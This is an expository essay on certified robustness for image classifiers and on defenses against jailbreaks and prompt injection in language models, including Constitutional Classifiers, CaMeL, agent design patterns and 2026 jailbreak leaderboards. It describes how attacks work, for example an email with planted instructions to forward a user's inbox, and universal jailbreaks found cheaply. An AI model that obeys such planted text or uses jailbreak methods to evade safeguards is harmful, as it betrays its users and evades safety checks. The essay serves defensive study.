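One kind of guarantee comes from limiting how fast a network's score can change. Suppose a network answers "cat" when its score is positive, and that moving the picture a distance *d* changes the score by at most *K* × *d*. The number *K* is a Lipschitz constant of the network. The answer can't change until the score reaches zero, so

radius = margin / *K*

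where the margin is the score's distance from zero. A picture with a score of 3 has a radius of 1.5 if *K* is 2. With more than two classes, the calculation compares the winning class with each rival and keeps the smallest radius.

A value of *K* that is both small and provably correct is hard to find. Multiplying the layers' constants together gives a correct value, but often not a small one. If each of 20 layers can double a distance, the product is about a million, and the radius for a score of 3 shrinks to three millionths. The true constant may be far smaller, because one layer may shrink the changes that another stretches. Designers therefore build layers that cannot stretch distances, which makes *K* equal to 1.

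*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) does this with orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect lists of numbers without changing the distances between them. Ordinary training would push a matrix away from this form, so LipNeXt updates it by small rotations and corrects the accumulated rounding errors after each pass through the data. The network also has to combine information from neighboring parts of a picture. Hu and colleagues prove that, of the simple filters usually used for this, only those that shift the picture, with or without reversing the signs, preserve every distance. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its numbers one place in each direction.

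Interval bound propagation also derives a guarantee from the network's internal calculations. It suits attacks that can change each brightness value by a limited amount, such as 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The method replaces each input number with the range it could take under attack, then calculates the resulting range for each number in the next layer, and so on up to the final scores.

Suppose an input *x* can be anything from 4 to 6. The first layer calculates *a* = *x* + 1 and *b* = *x* − 1, and the network answers "cat" if the score, *a* − *b*, is above 0.5. The score is always 2, so no attack can succeed. But the method bounds *a* (5 to 7) and *b* (3 to 5) separately, without accounting for the fact that they rise and fall together. It therefore calculates that the score is between 0 and 4 and can't certify the answer.

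A verifier can recover some of this by splitting the problem into cases. The method gives a score between 1 and 3 if *x* is between 4 and 5, and the same range if *x* is between 5 and 6. Both ranges are above 0.5, which proves the answer. In a large network, however, the number of cases can grow exponentially. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports tests in which the verifier had up to ten minutes per image.

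Researchers can make verification easier by training a network to keep its ranges narrow. De Palma compared networks trained this way with adversarially trained networks of the same design, on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Limit per value | Unaltered pictures right | Right under AutoAttack | Proved right (first 500 pictures) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 2/255 | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| Certified | 2/255 | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |
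| Adversarial | 8/255 | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| Certified | 8/255 | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% |

The 0.0% means that the verifier could not prove any of the adversarially trained network's answers safe in the time allowed, not that attackers can fool the network on every picture. At the 8/255 limit, the certified network's score under attack is only about a point higher than its proved score, so a better verifier would hardly help. The weakness is in the network, because training for narrow ranges lowered its score on unaltered pictures by 23 points. Someone who wanted the best available protection, with or without proof, would choose the adversarially trained network. De Palma notes that designs based on Lipschitz constants do better at this larger limit.

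The certified networks in the table were also trained to match the internal features of the adversarially trained networks, whose defense is heuristic. At the 2/255 limit, this raised accuracy on unaltered pictures by nearly two points and certified accuracy by one point.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing needs no access to the inside of the network. It makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the noise, *pA* the probability that the network gives the most common answer to a noisy copy, and *pB* the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the winner of the vote stays the same within the radius

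*R* = (*σ*/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − Φ⁻¹(*pB*))

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. If *pA* is 0.99 and *pB* is 0.01, the positions are 2.33 and −2.33. With *σ* = 0.5, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

The proof works because the noisy copies of two similar pictures overlap heavily, so the votes on them can't differ much. Cohen and colleagues found that the winning class loses votes fastest when the network's boundary between classes is a flat surface perpendicular to the direction of the attack. Even for this network, moving the picture a distance *d* reduces the winner's share only to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − *d*/*σ*), where Φ turns a position back into a probability. In the example, the share falls from 99% to 91% at a distance of 0.5, to 63% at 1.0 and to 50% at 1.16. A real network may keep the same answer at greater distances,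 but nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote alone.

A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 brightness values. A distance of 1.16 spread evenly over all of them changes each value by about three-quarters of one level out of 255, which is less than an ordinary image file can record. Nobody would notice if an attacker changed every value by two levels, but that moves the picture a distance of about 3, well outside the guarantee. The guarantee does cover an attacker who completely replaces any single value.

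Nobody can calculate *pA* exactly for a neural network, so researchers estimate it from a sample of noisy copies, sometimes as many as 100,000 per picture. The sample size also puts a ceiling on the radius. Suppose all *n* copies get the same answer. The true *pA* could still be slightly below 1, and a test with a one-in-1,000 chance of error can conclude only that it is at least 0.001^(1/*n*). For *σ* = 0.5 this gives:

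| Noisy copies, all with the same answer | Lowest *pA* the test can't rule out | Largest provable radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.17 |

Using a thousand times as much computation less than doubles the certified radius. Adding more noise raises the maximum radius but makes the pictures harder to recognize. When Cohen and colleagues increased the noise level *σ* from 0.25 to 0.5 and then to 1, accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 67% to 57% and then to 44%.

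### Certified accuracy on large photographs

Cohen and colleagues tested smoothing on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that was too difficult for other certified defenses at the time. Ordinary classifiers perform poorly on very noisy images, so *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) placed a noise remover in front of the classifier. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used a ready-made diffusion model as the noise remover in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022). Diffusion models generate images by removing noise. Combined with an off-the-shelf classifier and no further training, the model reached 71% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, 14 percentage points above the previous best. Carlini and Tramèr had also led the attack on the thirteen heuristic defenses, so at least some of the field's most successful attackers also built defenses.

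DensePure, another diffusion method from 2022, does better still at larger radii. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, compare it with other methods, and it still has the highest scores. The table combines their figures with those from the original papers:

| Certified accuracy on ImageNet | Radius 0.14 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 |
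|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | – | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Smoothing with a diffusion model, Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | – | 71% | 54.3% | 29.5% |
| DensePure, 2022 | – | – | 67.0% | 42.2% |
| LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues, 2026 | 41.2% | – | 22.4% | – |

These results are much better than those of an undefended network, whose certified accuracy is effectively zero. But an ordinary ResNet-50, the kind of network that Cohen and colleagues smoothed, gets about 76% of unaltered ImageNet pictures right, compared with 67% for their most accurate smoothed version. LipNeXt gets 57.0% right when trained for the small radius and 41.0% when trained for a radius of 1. The difference is smaller on CIFAR-10, where the largest LipNeXt model gets 92.7% right and the ordinary reference model in *VanillaBench* gets 99.44%, but LipNeXt still makes 13 times as many mistakes.

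At a radius of 1, LipNeXt has not yet matched what smoothing achieved in 2019, even with two billion parameters. Its advantages are that it needs only one run per picture and its guarantee has no chance of statistical error. Hu and colleagues argue that even an error rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses. But LipNeXt misclassifies 59% of unaltered pictures at that radius, so this is a strange reason to prefer it.

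LipNeXt is better evidence that Lipschitz networks can scale. Earlier ones mostly had fewer than 100 million parameters and gained little from adding more. On a 400-class version of ImageNet, each doubling of LipNeXt's width, which roughly quadruples its parameters, added more than three points of certified accuracy at a radius of 1. On the full ImageNet, going from one billion to two billion parameters raised certified accuracy from 21.1% to 22.4%. If every further doubling of parameters added the same 1.3 points, LipNeXt would need about 11 more doublings to reach the 37% from 2019, and would then have several trillion parameters. This extrapolation from two models is crude, but it suggests that size alone will not be enough.

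### Cheaper certificates with weaker promises

The most accurate certificates are also the slowest to compute. Emmanouilidis and colleagues measured about 36 minutes per ImageNet image for DensePure, 26 for the method of Carlini and colleagues, and 3 for plain smoothing. At DensePure's speed, a thousand images would take 25 days. A company could get an answer sooner by spreading the noisy copies over many processors, but it would still have to pay for all the computing.

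Several groups tried to make certification faster in 2026. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation, and reports certifying nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing, with higher certified accuracy. Emmanouilidis and colleagues limit how fast a pretrained network's output can change near each picture, and reach 45.7% at a radius of 1 in under three minutes. However, they only estimate that limit, and if the estimate is too low, the radius will be too large. Their certificate is therefore closer to a heuristic defense than the word "certificate" implies.

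Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, openly relax the guarantee. They say smoothing often takes too much computation to deploy, even with 2,000 runs per picture. Their substitute runs the network on one noisy copy and approves the answer if its score is above a threshold. They set the threshold using sample pictures, so that on average an attacker can change the answer and still get it approved for at most 5% of future pictures. On ImageNet, at a radius of 0.14, the substitute approved 56% of pictures, compared with 70% for full smoothing. The whole process took 51 runs, 50 to choose the answer by vote and one to test it. A more cautious version, which falls back on full smoothing when the quick test rejects a picture, needed 829.

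An average guarantee is reasonable if attackers have to alter pictures they didn't choose, such as photographs that customers upload. It is much weaker if attackers can choose the starting picture, because they can search for pictures on which the quick test fails.

### Whether random seeds explain the gains

A number called a seed determines the random choices made in training a network, such as its starting weights. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks on handwritten digits, changing only the seed. All ten had almost the same accuracy, but when each brightness value could change by up to 0.007, the share of pictures a verifier could certify varied widely, with a mean of 54.3% and a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Eleven papers Le and Cao surveyed reported gains of at most 2 to 10 points, and none gave an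 error range.

The experiment does not show that those gains were luck. Le and Cao checked only 100 pictures per network, and they used small networks with ordinary training that were not designed to be certifiable. Scores also varied most where certification was changing fastest, with the mean falling from 81.6% at a limit of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008. If most of one network's certificates fail just below 0.007 and most of another's fail just above it, their scores at 0.007 will be very different even though the networks are almost equally robust.

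In a second test, on photographs of Mars with and without frost, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 points at five of the six limits, close to the median gain in the eleven papers, and 11.8 points at the other. Results varied much less for De Palma's networks, which had certified training. Over six runs on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of their certified accuracy was about half a point or less. Researchers should report how much their results vary, but for networks trained to be certifiable, a gain of several points is unlikely to come from the random seed.

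Unfair comparisons can also exaggerate progress. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) combines smoothing with Lipschitz limits and reports 55.6% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. It lists 0% for ordinary smoothing at the same radius and noise level, where Cohen and colleagues had reported 49%. The improvement over Cohen's figure is less than 7 points.

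### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate guarantees that nearby pictures get the same answer, but not that the answer is right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a classifier that ignores the picture and answers "cat" 75% of the time. With *σ* = 0.5 and two classes, smoothing certifies "cat" for every picture, with a radius of 0.34. In the ImageNet test by Zargarbashi and colleagues, full smoothing of a real network certified 70.1% of the pictures, but only 56.1% were both certified and correct, so a fifth of the certified answers were wrong. Certified accuracy excludes these mistakes, but calculating it requires the right labels, which a company using the system would not have.

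An attacked picture can also get a certificate. Suppose an attacker moves a photograph of a cat a distance of 2, so that the system classifies it as a dog, and the system then certifies that label with a radius of 1. The certificate is correct, because every picture within a distance of 1 gets the same label, but the original is 2 away. If the attacker could have moved the picture by at most 1, the original would have been inside the radius and the certificate would have ruled out a successful attack. A certificate therefore protects against attacks only if something limits how far the attacker can move the picture, and in practice usually nothing does. Rotating a photograph slightly can move it a long way by this measure without making it look suspicious.

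Certificates can even help attackers. An attacker who learns that an image has a certified radius of 1 can skip searching for adversarial examples closer than that. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. They also worry that a company with a "guaranteed" model will neglect its other protections, and warn of "security theater".

They consider the reply that a partial guarantee is better than none. They accept that it improves security, but think the word "guarantee" will mislead people who don't know its limits. This is an argument for describing certificates more carefully, and it applies at least as much to heuristic defenses whose designers overstate them. Attacks outside the limit are also a problem for adversarial training, which has no guarantee inside it either.

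The software that produces certificates can also be wrong, because computers round numbers while many proofs assume exact arithmetic. Le and Cao cite a benchmark on which 3% of verification tools' verdicts were incorrect for this reason, and a 2025 competition in which the same check gave different results on different hardware.

Within these limits, certificates have withstood attack in a way that heuristic defenses could not. No attack has refuted the theorem that Cohen and colleagues published in 2019, and later work has only raised the certified accuracy. Referees can judge a certified defense by checking the proof and the code, without inventing an adaptive attack. This removes much of the reviewing problem that let broken defenses into conferences.

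### The search for a deployed use

Certified defenses remain mostly in the laboratory. Cullen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that certification research was still at a low level of technology readiness, and the 2026 papers describe further experiments, not products. Dhar and colleagues tested their method on chest X-rays as well as ordinary photographs. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applied smoothing to a system that detects intrusions in network traffic. The system withstood the attacks tried on it more often than its certificates guaranteed, by up to 30 percentage points on one dataset. Part of that gap arises because the attack test counted only inputs that the system had classified correctly before the attack. The rest suggests that the certificates were conservative or that stronger attacks would have succeeded more often.

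Certification is more promising for small networks in safety-critical equipment. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a verifier to check prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Each network has only five inputs, such as the distance to another aircraft and its speed. The verifier could therefore prove that a network gives suitable advice over a whole range of situations, while an image certificate covers only images very similar to one picture. Engineers can also justify the range using physical limits, such as an aircraft's maximum speed. But this protects against accidents and bad design more than against an intelligent attacker.

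Differential privacy limits how much published statistics can reveal about any one person. The US Census Bureau used it for the 2020 census, which shows that a mathematical guarantee can be deployed even if it makes results less accurate. The first guarantee for smoothing used the mathematics of differential privacy, and Cullen and colleagues recommend copying OpenDP, an open project in which programmers check the proofs and code behind privacy tools. But the Census Bureau had a legal duty to keep people's answers confidential. Few companies have a comparable duty to protect their classifiers against imperceptible changes to photographs, and doing so would mean accepting more mistakes on every customer's pictures.

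### Whether the demand for proof narrowed the field

Attacks encouraged research on certified defenses. Cohen and colleagues cite the attacks that broke heuristic defenses as the reason for studying certified ones. Carlini had also observed that referees tended to reject defenses with modest claims. Nobody knows how to solve the whole problem, so a researcher who wants to make a claim that no attack can break has to choose a problem small enough for a proof.

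The mathematics seems to have influenced which threats researchers study. Cohen and colleagues showed that the guarantee from bell-curve noise covers exactly the pictures within a certain overall distance of the original, so that distance became the natural threat model for smoothing. Cullen and colleagues find that most certification research concerns classifiers with distance limits of this sort. The single survey of certified robustness supplied 29% of the defense entries in Zhang's count of AI security papers. If few of those defenses protect anyone, the shortage of practical defense research is worse than Zhang's headline ratio suggests.

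However, this doesn't show that the demand for proof drew people away from more useful work. Katz's verifier, built to check safety-critical systems, appeared in early 2017, before Carlini and Wagner broke the ten detectors. Attack researchers had also adopted distance limits before anyone could certify a large network, so the problem was already narrow when certification researchers took it up. Some of the mathematicians who work on certification might never have studied phishing or malware anyway.

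Conference records could help settle the question. If referees rejected well-tested defenses for restricted attackers more often than certified defenses of similar practical value, that would be evidence of a bias toward proof. Career histories could show whether researchers whose heuristic defenses were broken in 2018 moved to certification more often than colleagues whose defenses nobody attacked. A conference could also promise, as an experiment, to judge some defense papers only on whether their defenses stop a realistic attacker with acceptable trade-offs, and then see whether researchers who now write proofs submit a different kind of work.

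## Language models: broken defenses and the safeguards now in use

Certificates for image classifiers depend on a limit on how much an attacker may change a picture. Nobody has found a useful equivalent for language models, because users can type anything. Companies instead protect these models with several layers of defense, each of which stops some attacks, and restrict what the models can do. By 2026 the best of these protections had made attacks much slower and more expensive, but some leading models were still cheap to break.

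A jailbreak is a message a user writes to get help that a model's safeguards should block, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in material a model reads, such as an email or a web page, to make the model act against its user's wishes. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) describes how a team from several laboratories defeated twelve published defenses against these threats. The papers that introduced most of these defenses had reported near-zero attack success.

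### Harder to define, search for and measure

Defenses for image classifiers failed in much the same way from 2017 to 2020. In *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the situation is now worse. Their co-authors include Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who broke many of the image defenses.

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if a change of at most 8/255 produces the wrong label. Harmful text has no comparable definition, and people without expert training can't easily tell whether bomb instructions would work. It is also unclear which attacks should count. Image researchers limited how much a picture could change because replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog doesn't expose a flaw in the classifier. A language model should withhold certain information whatever the user types, so there is no natural reason to limit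 the input. But getting a model to repeat a harmful passage that the user supplied doesn't reveal a weakness.

Strong attacks are harder to find automatically as well. Words can't be changed by small amounts the way pixels can, so an attacker can't simply follow the gradient. Rando and colleagues report that skilled people still find better attacks than automatic methods do. This also hurts defenders, because adversarial training worked on images only when strong attacks could be generated with little compute. Designers of defenses for language models have mostly trained against known attacks.

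Many researchers measure an attack's success by using another language model to judge whether the answer is harmful. Suppose a defense filters answers by the same signs the judge uses, and it blocks 950 out of 1,000 harmful answers. If the judge misses the other 50, the measured success rate is zero, although 5% of the harmful answers got through. A model that refuses every request would also get a perfect score, so a fair test has to measure usefulness too. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones. Even a good test can be impossible to repeat, because companies often change their models without announcing it.

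### The case that progress is real

Rando and colleagues also record several opposing views. Some researchers think the problems look harder only because the field has moved from toy versions to real ones. There is a lot of truth in this, as critics of the image research had already pointed out. Rando and colleagues reply, much as that research's defenders did, that a field unable to solve an exact problem is unlikely to solve a vague one. They want researchers to state in each paper whether they aim to expose a real danger or to advance the science, and they recommend well-defined problems for the second aim. That would make results easier to compare but, judging by the image research, might not protect many people.

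Others expect jailbreaks to be easier to prevent than adversarial examples. They argue that an image classifier must still recognize guacamole while never calling a cat guacamole, whereas a language model could never explain how to build explosives under any circumstances. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take too many forms for anyone to check that a model will never reveal it.

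A third group points out that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of typical attacks, but they see little improvement against the strongest ones. They also accept that complex layers of protection have kept harmful content from users, but they worry that outsiders can't test a system whose workings are secret, since secrecy has hidden serious weaknesses in other products before.

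The disagreement is partly about what should count as progress. Rando and colleagues are right that no defense for language models has a proof comparable to the one behind randomized smoothing. But a company can protect people by making attacks take longer, and there is now some evidence about how much longer they take.

### Classifiers around the model

Anthropic's main protection against jailbreaks is a set of classifiers that monitor conversations with its models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company built the first version. Its designers wrote a "constitution", a list in plain English of what to allow and what to block. For example, it allowed explanations of high-school chemistry but not help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote many example conversations of each kind, and software translated and rephrased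 them to add variety. The designers trained two classifiers on these examples. One checks the user's message, and the other checks the model's answer as the model produces it and can stop it partway through. If a new danger appears, the designers can add it to the list and retrain the classifiers.

The classifiers work alongside the model's own training to refuse harmful requests. An extra layer of defense is most useful if it misses different attacks from the others. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, one attack in 1,000 gets past all three, but if they all miss the same attacks, one in ten does.

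Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most harmful requests in a subject. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. However, the prototype refused far too many harmless requests for everyday use.

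Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version, which refused an extra 0.38% of real requests and needed 23.7% more computing. In automated tests it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. The best-known evidence of strength therefore comes from a different system than the low refusal and computing figures.

Later attackers found weaknesses in the design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's response. A new classifier reads each answer together with the question, because an answer can look harmless on its own. This made serious failures rarer but took 50% more computing, so the designers added a check that runs first and needs less computing.

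Suppose that checking every conversation with the large classifier costs $300 a day. A small classifier that checks every conversation for $100 and sends the most suspicious 10% to the large one brings the total to $130. The final system replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the language model already calculates while writing its answer. The probe costs almost nothing and sends 5.5% of conversations to the large classifier, so the total falls to about $17. The probe also tends to make different mistakes from the large classifier, so combining their scores catches more attacks than either does alone.

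| System | Computing, compared with the older system | Serious failures found | Attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, two separate classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a large one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a large classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

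A serious failure here is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. The savings in computing are clear, but the gain in strength is less certain. If the final system were no stronger than the oldest one, attackers would find about four serious failures in 198,000 attempts on average, but they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from the earlier paper. A fairer comparison is with their own copy of the older system, which refused only 0.073%.

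No one found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. This is encouraging, but paid attackers had also failed to find one for the version with two classifiers. Experts outside the bounty program later found one for that version with automated tools and a lot of effort.

In this case, attacks led directly to better protection. Anthropic paid for the attacks, could repair what they exposed, and measured the burden each repair placed on ordinary users. Academics who design defenses can seldom do all three. However, Anthropic leaves some details of its classifiers unpublished for security reasons, which is the kind of secrecy that worries Rando and colleagues.

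### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

Classifiers are less suited to stopping prompt injection. This attack matters most for agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email or a web browser. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, traces the problem to models receiving a user's instructions and a stranger's email as one stream of text. No known method reliably makes a model obey the user's instructions and treat the email only as information.

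CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, assumes that malicious text will sometimes fool a model and limits what happens next. Like a memory-safe language, it aims to rule out a class of failure by construction. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. One model, called the privileged model, sees only this request and turns it into a short program:

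```python
message = get_latest_email()
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's address?", message)
send_email(to=address, text="Our meeting is tomorrow.")
```

CaMeL then proceeds as follows:

1. The program fixes which actions will happen and in what order. The privileged model has not read the email, so nothing in the email could have influenced this choice.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the first line. It fetches the email and tags it as coming from an untrusted source.
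3. A second model, called the quarantined model, reads the email and returns an address. It has no tools, so it can't send or delete anything. The interpreter tags the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
4. Before running the last line, the interpreter checks a rule that allows email only to trusted recipients. If Bob's address is on the user's approved list, the reminder goes out. If not, the interpreter can ask the user.

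If the email contains an instruction to forward the user's whole inbox, the quarantined model may try to obey, but the program has no step that forwards anything. The malicious text could still make the model return the wrong address. Willison proposed the two-model design in 2023, and CaMeL's designers pointed out this gap and added the tags and rules to close it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) confirms both the gap and the fix with computer-checked proofs. In its example, the two models alone can leak private notes, while tags like CaMeL's prevent the leak. It also shows that tracking only the data with tags is not enough for every program, because untrusted information can influence which steps run.

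This protection makes an agent somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an agent without protection. It therefore completed about one-twelfth fewer tasks, a loss that many companies would probably accept for an agent with access to their bank accounts.

The rules may be a bigger obstacle. Somebody has to write and update them, and if they are too strict, the assistant will constantly ask for permission. Willison worries that tired users will approve everything, and admits to struggling with such rules himself after two decades of work on software security.

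CaMeL also checks each action only when the program reaches it. Suppose a company requires approval before its assistant disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL could investigate an alert for an hour before it detects that the plan has no approval step. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole plan before it starts. If the plan breaks a rule, the privileged model receives an explanation and tries to revise it. The check treats loops in a simplified way, so it may reject some safe plans.

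### Giving agents less freedom

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) list CaMeL's approach as one of six ways to build a safer agent. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to be reliably secure while built on today's kind of language model. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

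| Design | Restriction on the agent | What malicious text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Influence the choice among listed actions, if it is in the request |
| Plan, then execute | Decides on all actions before reading anything untrusted | Change the content of an email or other action |
| Map-reduce | Uses a separate model for each document and accepts only simple answers, such as yes or no | Cause a wrong answer about its own document |
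| Two models | Lets one model act and another read | Change the information the reader extracts |
| Code, then execute | Follows a program written beforehand, as CaMeL does | Change information that the program's rules allow through |
| Context minimization | Removes the user's message before writing the reply | Influence the steps taken before the removal |

Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounting department. One malicious file could make an ordinary agent send private documents to a stranger. In the map-reduce design, a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker could still get the malicious file sent to accounting, but could have done the same with a fake invoice.

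Other tasks leave more room for harm. If a user asks an agent to send today's schedule to their boss, a malicious calendar entry can change what the boss reads, even though it can't change the recipient. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues don't present their designs as complete solutions, and they recommend adding general precautions such as asking the user to confirm sensitive actions.

These designs also work poorly if the agent has to read untrusted material to find out what to do, as when a user asks it to follow the instructions on a web page. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) identifies another difficulty for agents that operate a computer with a mouse and keyboard. It is easy to write a rule about sending email but hard to write one about clicking, because the same click can open a menu or pay a bill. The designs are therefore easiest to use for narrow jobs like sorting invoices, while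 companies often want agents that can do almost anything.

These designs are appealing because they don't depend on guessing the attacker's next message, but there is less public evidence that companies use them than that companies use classifiers. Carlini and Tramèr helped design CaMeL, and Tramèr also worked on the six patterns.

### Comparing the safeguards in use

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, compared four leading models in July 2026. It used 360 requests for help in five areas: cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, and explosive weapons. The researchers prepared 1,500 attacks by combining techniques that were mostly public already. Software chose the combinations at random for 1,000 attacks, and an experienced attacker chose them for the other 500. The researchers called an attack universal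 if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of the five areas.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

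The two failures are more informative than the two successes. Timm and colleagues prepared every attack in advance and left out methods that adapt to the model's responses, so a determined attacker could do better. Their automatic graders also missed about 24% of the harmful answers that people recognized. If they missed the same share for every attack, one that actually worked on 95% of requests would score only about 73% and would not count as universal. The two models that resisted the attacks could therefore be weaker than their zeros suggest, though the gap between them and the other two is too large for grading errors to explain.

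FAR.AI had also helped test earlier safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies whose models withstood its attacks. According to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, its findings led OpenAI and Google to make fixes, and GPT-5's safeguards were stronger than those of an earlier OpenAI model, o3. Anthropic and OpenAI may therefore have had more practice against FAR.AI's style of attack. That would make the comparison less fair, but would also suggest that working with attackers improves safeguards.

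FAR.AI published a minimum standard for safeguards alongside the leaderboard. Under this standard, a model should withstand common, publicly known jailbreaks, using protections already in other developers' products. These include filters on questions and answers, probes of the model's internal calculations, and monitoring of the model's written reasoning. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) credits the stronger results to more than a year of steady investment in layers like these. The test didn't remove the layers one at a time, so it can't show which of them mattered most.

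The standard makes attacks useful in a way that academic contests often don't. Breaking Grok 4.5 for $58 shows that its safeguards are weaker than its competitors', even though it doesn't refute a general belief about language models. A company can hardly reply that better protection is impossible when two others are selling it. Grok's record suggests that specific repairs help. The expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons against Grok 4.3 but none against Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, the newer model did about as badly as the old one or worse.

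The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests models before and after release. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Xander Davies reported that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, though his team still broke every system it tested. More capable models were not much safer, since capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in how well models resisted. Davies attributes the improvement to engineers who worked specifically on safeguards.

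More recent results also show large differences between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the security company Gray Swan, estimates how often a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In November 2026, its estimates for chemical weapons were 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan and FAR.AI use different tests, so their results can't be compared to measure how much Google has improved since Gemini 3.1 Pro.

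Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI and has studied these attacks for a decade, was fairly pessimistic about defenses until recently but has become less so, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. The leaderboard supports this change of mind only for some companies. When one model refuses, an attacker can try another, so strong safeguards on Claude do little good if Grok gives equally useful help for $58.

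### When one success should refute a defense

Nasr and colleagues hold that a defense can't be considered robust if any adaptive attack succeeds against it. They gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defense worked, not how hard it was to break. This is a fair test of defenses whose designers report that almost no attacks succeed. But it treats a safeguard that fails after ten minutes the same as one that fails after seven hours, and the difference may matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to use one.

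For prompt injection, the strict standard is mostly right. Willison argues that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in software security. If an attacker sends the same malicious email to a million people whose assistants will read it, a 1% success rate would produce 10,000 victims, and the attacker would lose almost nothing from the other 990,000 failures. This is a strong reason to prefer designs like CaMeL, which limit the damage even when a model follows malicious instructions.

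A company that runs a language model can watch for repeated jailbreak attempts. If each attempt has a 1.4% chance of success, which is Gray Swan's figure, and attempts are independent, someone who can try 50 times has about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once. If the company closes the account after five suspicious messages, the chance falls to about 7%. The attacker can open more accounts, but this takes time and creates more opportunities to get caught. One success is also not enough to build a weapon, which would require many correct answers.

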